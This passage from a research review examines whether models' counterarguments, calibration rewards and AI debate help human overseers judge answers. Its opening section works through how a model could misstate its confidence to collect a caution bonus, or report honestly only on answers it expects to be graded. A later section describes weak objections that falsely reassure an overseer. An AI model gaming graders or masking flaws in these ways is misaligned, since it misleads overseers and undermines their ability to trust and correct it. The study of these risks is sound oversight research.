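A natural way to discourage feigned doubt is to reward calibration with a proper scoring rule. Under the RLCR reward, a model that estimates 90% but states 60% receives (0.9 − 0.6)², or 0.09, less on average than if it had stated 90%. Feigning doubt therefore lowers the model's expected reward if nothing else in the reward favors it.

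Suppose, though, that a grader adds a small bonus for seeming careful, which rises from 0 at full confidence to *b* at zero confidence. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward for stating *q* is

p² − (q − p)² + b(1 − q)

This is highest when *q* is *p* − *b*/2. With a bonus of 0.2, the model does best by stating a probability 10 points below its own estimate on every answer (or 0%, if its estimate is below 10%). An overseer with a record of past results could correct this almost uniform shift.

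Checking only some of the answers is enough if the rest get no reward for apparent caution and the model can't predict which ones will be checked. But any bonus for caution on the unchecked answers then has a larger effect. If a share *k* of answers gets the calibrated reward and the rest get only a bonus of size *b*, the best report is lower than the model's true estimate by *b*(1 − *k*)/(2*k*). When one answer in ten is checked, a bonus of just 0.02 lowers the best report by 9 percentage points.

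A model that can tell which answers will be checked can report its uncertainty honestly on arithmetic, where a program compares the answer with the truth, and merely sound careful about whether a business plan will work. This is easier than reporting honestly on both. Models do seem to keep track of when they will be checked. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of Claude Opus 4.8 that found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

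Some of these questions can be scored later, once a forecast comes true or a patch fails. Others, such as whether an argument is sound or a long-term plan is wise, may never have an agreed outcome, so a grader can judge only how reasonable the doubt looks. The grader must also judge the objections by how reasonable they look, since the scoring rule doesn't cover them even when the answer can be checked.

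## What human overseers do with a model's counterarguments

Even honest doubts are useful only if they help an overseer make better decisions. Overseers can make two kinds of mistake, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls over-reliance (accepting a wrong answer) and under-reliance (rejecting a right one). Making people suspicious of everything a model writes reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

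### Confidence and wording

People who see only a model's answer and explanation can barely tell whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people read answers and explanations from three older models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' word probabilities, which the participants didn't see.

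In a second experiment, another 179 people read versions in which the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Less certain wording lowered their confidence, while longer explanations raised it without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the estimates for which the wording matched the model's word probabilities, both calibration and AUROC improved. So wording that reflects these probabilities can help people judge a model's answers, even without a number.

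But participants' own answers didn't get more accurate. Most of them knew little about the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A person can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one, though this could still help an overseer who can send doubtful answers to an expert.

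Asking a model to express doubt can also lead it to give bad reasons for that doubt. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity" when asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

There is less evidence about showing people an AI's confidence as a number. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that seeing this number helped people follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong, while written explanations did little to change their reliance. The number can help only if it is informative about whether the AI is right, and the confidence that models state often isn't.

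No study seems to have compared showing people a confidence number, a counterargument, or both. In the closest comparison, Steyvers and colleagues showed people either long explanations or only the answer and how sure the model was. People who saw reasons were more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54, against 0.57 without reasons). Most of those reasons supported the answer, though, so counterarguments could work differently.

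### Explanations

Ordinary explanations tend to make people rely more on an AI's answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found this when 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented chatbot. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or links to sources. Sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

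People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, although only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Contradictions may be useful because a reader can notice them without knowing the subject. A counterargument that shows a conflict between two parts of the answer could help in a similar way.

In another experiment, explanations reduced both kinds of mistake. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of its right answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both were the best results among the kinds of help tested. Perhaps explanations helped more here because LSAT questions contain everything needed to check an argument, whereas a reader who doesn't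 know the facts can't check an explanation of a factual answer in the same way.

### Arguments on both sides

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested something closer to counterarguments. Eighty people, 16 in each of five groups, judged whether 20 difficult claims were true. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation. Another saw no verdict, only two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The table shows how often people judged correctly when ChatGPT's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

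| What people saw | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

When people saw ChatGPT's verdict, they accepted 65% of its mistakes and rejected 13% of its right answers. When they saw arguments on both sides, they accepted 44% of its mistakes and rejected 27% of its right answers. Both differences were statistically significant.

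At these rates, arguments on both sides lead to more correct decisions only if more than 40% of the model's verdicts are wrong. In the study, 22% were wrong. But arguments on both sides could still be worthwhile when the model is wrong less often, if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

People most often chose the side with the stronger argument, which was sometimes wrong. One argument for a false claim just asserted that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth. In other cases, ChatGPT ignored the instruction to argue both sides and gave the same answer on each, so readers could tell that it had no good argument for the alternative. Newer models are better at arguing for wrong answers, so overseers may not get this clue.

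Hiding the verdict may have caused some of the under-reliance, because people could no longer follow a model that was usually right. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who saw both arguments could still ask the model for its answer. The 192 participants each answered four questions on law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language. They all knew that the model was right most of the time and could question it, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

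Overall accuracy was 73% for people who read both arguments and 69% for people who didn't, and the planned test showed no significant benefit. Both groups were less accurate than the model, which scored 75%. Reading the arguments made people more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, without a matching loss on questions it had got right, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

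The counterarguments also made people less willing to follow the model. On average, they raised the odds they gave its answer about threefold, compared with fivefold in the other group. Since the model was usually right, this caution made their probabilities less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329.

Other ways of introducing doubt have had similar costs. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI was accurate or not. Showing people an alternative answer may not help either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two best answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. They became more accurate on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, but did not improve meaningfully on the 76 it had got wrong.

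### Checking an answer after seeing it

Counterarguments might help more if overseers had time to investigate them, but Recchia and colleagues' second study suggests that seeing the model's answer first can hinder the investigation. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They knew GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was right 75% of the time.

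After doing research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even in a group that earned an extra $15 for every right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. They call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, in this case that the model was probably right.

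Half of the freelancers also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that might expose a mistake in its answer. One list included a question about the exact meaning of two Lojban verbs, because the answer depended on which of them meant "cry". This method resembles Walters and colleagues' instruction to list unknowns, except that the model wrote the list and a person had to use it.

The questions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. People who received them moved just as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as the others did, but less far towards its right ones, so the questions increased under-reliance without reducing over-reliance. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction, so better questions might have worked.

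Ten other people researched the same questions without AI help. They also got 73% right, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main study. The group is too small to show that people do better without the model's answer, but the result raises the possibility that overseers should form a view before seeing it.

### When a second model supplies the objections

When a model argues against itself, no opponent points out its weak objections. In debate, two models defend different answers and a judge decides between them. Each debater has an incentive to find the most damaging flaw in the other's case and can rebut the other's bad objections. The debaters are often copies of one model, so they differ mostly in their goals, not their knowledge.

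*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after either a three-round debate or a conversation with one AI adviser. The adviser argued for the right answer about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

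| Accuracy, before → after | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Skeptical views | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Everyone | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

Debate did better overall. People's confidence had a Brier score of 0.231 after debates, compared with 0.335 after talking to one adviser. The advantage was clearest for people with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one much less often after a debate. For people with skeptical views, the difference in final accuracy between debate and one adviser wasn't statistically significant.

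An adviser that is wrong half the time is easy to outperform, though. In Rahman and colleagues' sessions, people's final decisions were correct 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, an adviser right more than about 70% of the time would have led to more correct decisions than debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes the related criticism that an adviser assigned to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse can be artificially weak. When Recchia and colleagues wrote, they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a modern frontier model that chose which answer to defend.

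*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used stronger debaters, copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The 507 participants judged statements about little-known science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to one adviser changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%.

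The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the judges' final accuracy wasn't clearly better than guessing. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates and 53 of them ended up right, compared with the 46 expected from guessing. The debate group also began well below 50%, so abandoning their first answers and guessing would have improved their accuracy.

People's confidence after debating was more useful. People who had read a debate on the statement they were judging were right 61.3% of the time, and 75.0% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. Only 27.6% of the judgments were that confident. An overseer could accept those and send the rest for checking.

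Earlier results were mixed too. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates didn't improve accuracy on reading-comprehension questions when people couldn't see the whole text. But debate beat a single adviser when debaters could draw on a text the judge couldn't read. This suggests debate helps most when it brings out evidence the overseer lacks. A model's counterargument might also help most when it points to such evidence, like the later function that one of Kaddour and colleagues' bug hunters found.

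How a debater argues can also sway judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 369 people that tactics such as jargon and fallacies shifted verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

None of these experiments compared debate with a model's objections to its own answer. Si and colleagues' two-sided explanations come closest to a case between the two, since one model wrote both arguments but neither was a reply to the other. *Cognitive Science*, a list of research questions from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), includes the question of whether people could tell which of two copies of a model was right if one pointed out flaws in the other's argument. It also calls for tests of cross-examination, which might stop debaters from winning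 through ambiguous language.

AISI's list also includes more basic open questions about human supervision: whether people tend to ignore help from weaker AI systems or follow it slavishly, whether more time to reflect improves their judgments, and whether questioning a model helps them find its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment and found that people were less likely to answer factual questions correctly if they had more than one exchange with the model. But this may be because people talk longer with the model when a question is hard.

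### Reassurance from weak objections

Suppose a model writes a program to delete old customer records, but a bug makes it delete current ones too. When the overseer asks for objections, the model writes two polished paragraphs about unclear variable names and slow performance. The overseer sees that neither problem is serious and concludes that the model looked hard and found nothing worse, so the program seems safer than it would have without any objections.

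A mild list of counterarguments should reassure an overseer only if the model would probably have found and reported a serious mistake. Patel and colleagues' coding models usually missed the defects in their tasks, so a mild list is weak reassurance. An overseer may be reassured anyway, because fluent writing can make a weak search look thorough.

No experiment seems to have tested whether weak objections reassure people in this way, but some indirect evidence suggests they might. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues' participants asked fewer follow-up questions when they saw an explanation. Hu and Simmons' volunteers tended to become slightly surer of a prediction after estimating how likely the alternatives were.

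A fluent but mistaken objection can also turn an overseer against a right answer. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that models' explanations made wrong answers look right to both people and other models. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), AI counterarguments led some people to reverse their judgments on moral dilemmas, more often when they had been unsure at first. The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study could not test whether counterarguments improve decisions.

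Researchers could test whether objections reassure people by showing them the same wrong answer with no objection, a trivial objection or the objection that exposes the mistake. If more people accepted the answer with a trivial objection than with none, the objection would have reassured them. To measure under-reliance, the researchers would also need to show right answers with each kind of objection. Koriat and colleagues' volunteers were about as confident after writing strong objections as after writing weak ones. It would be useful to know whether people pay more attention to the strength of objections when a model writes them.

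### Fatigue from constant objections

When a prompt requires an objection to every answer, most objections to an accurate model's work will be false alarms. If the model gets 95 of 100 answers right, an overseer would investigate 19 objections to right answers for every objection to a wrong one. At two minutes each, reading all 100 objections would take more than three hours and could reveal at most five mistakes. Many overseers would probably start to skim, and might then miss an objection that identified a real mistake.

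This is also conjecture. AISI raises a similar worry that people who audit AI systems may struggle to stay attentive enough to catch rare failures when nearly everything they review is fine. It lists ways to reduce this problem as a research topic. But the problem it describes comes from failures being rare, so it would remain even if the model raised no objections.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that methods that force people to engage with an AI's advice reduce over-reliance but make the experience less pleasant. The benefit isn't assured either. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that made people question an AI's plans for writing tasks, and found no significant differences in how often they doubted error-free output.

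Whether overseers learn to ignore objections may depend on whether they find out which answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. For some people, the AI was right in the early conversations, and for others it was wrong in all of them. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they trusted the accurate AI 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the accurate AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

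Jones and colleagues tested advice rather than objections, but the same pattern could apply. Overseers who get prompt feedback might quickly learn to ignore objections that rarely matter, while those without feedback might keep reading objections but wouldn't learn which ones deserve attention.

Showing objections only when the model has serious doubts would reduce false alarms, but people might then assume that an answer without an objection is safe. That would be a mistake if the model missed most of its errors, as Zhao and colleagues' model did when it volunteered doubts.

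An experiment could compare the two policies over several weeks of realistic work. One group of overseers would see an objection to every answer, another would see objections only to answers the model doubted, and a third would see none. The researchers would plant serious mistakes early and late, some with an accurate objection and some with none. If constant objections cause fatigue, the group that sees one every time should catch fewer of the late mistakes than of the early ones, and this decline should be larger than in the group that sees none.
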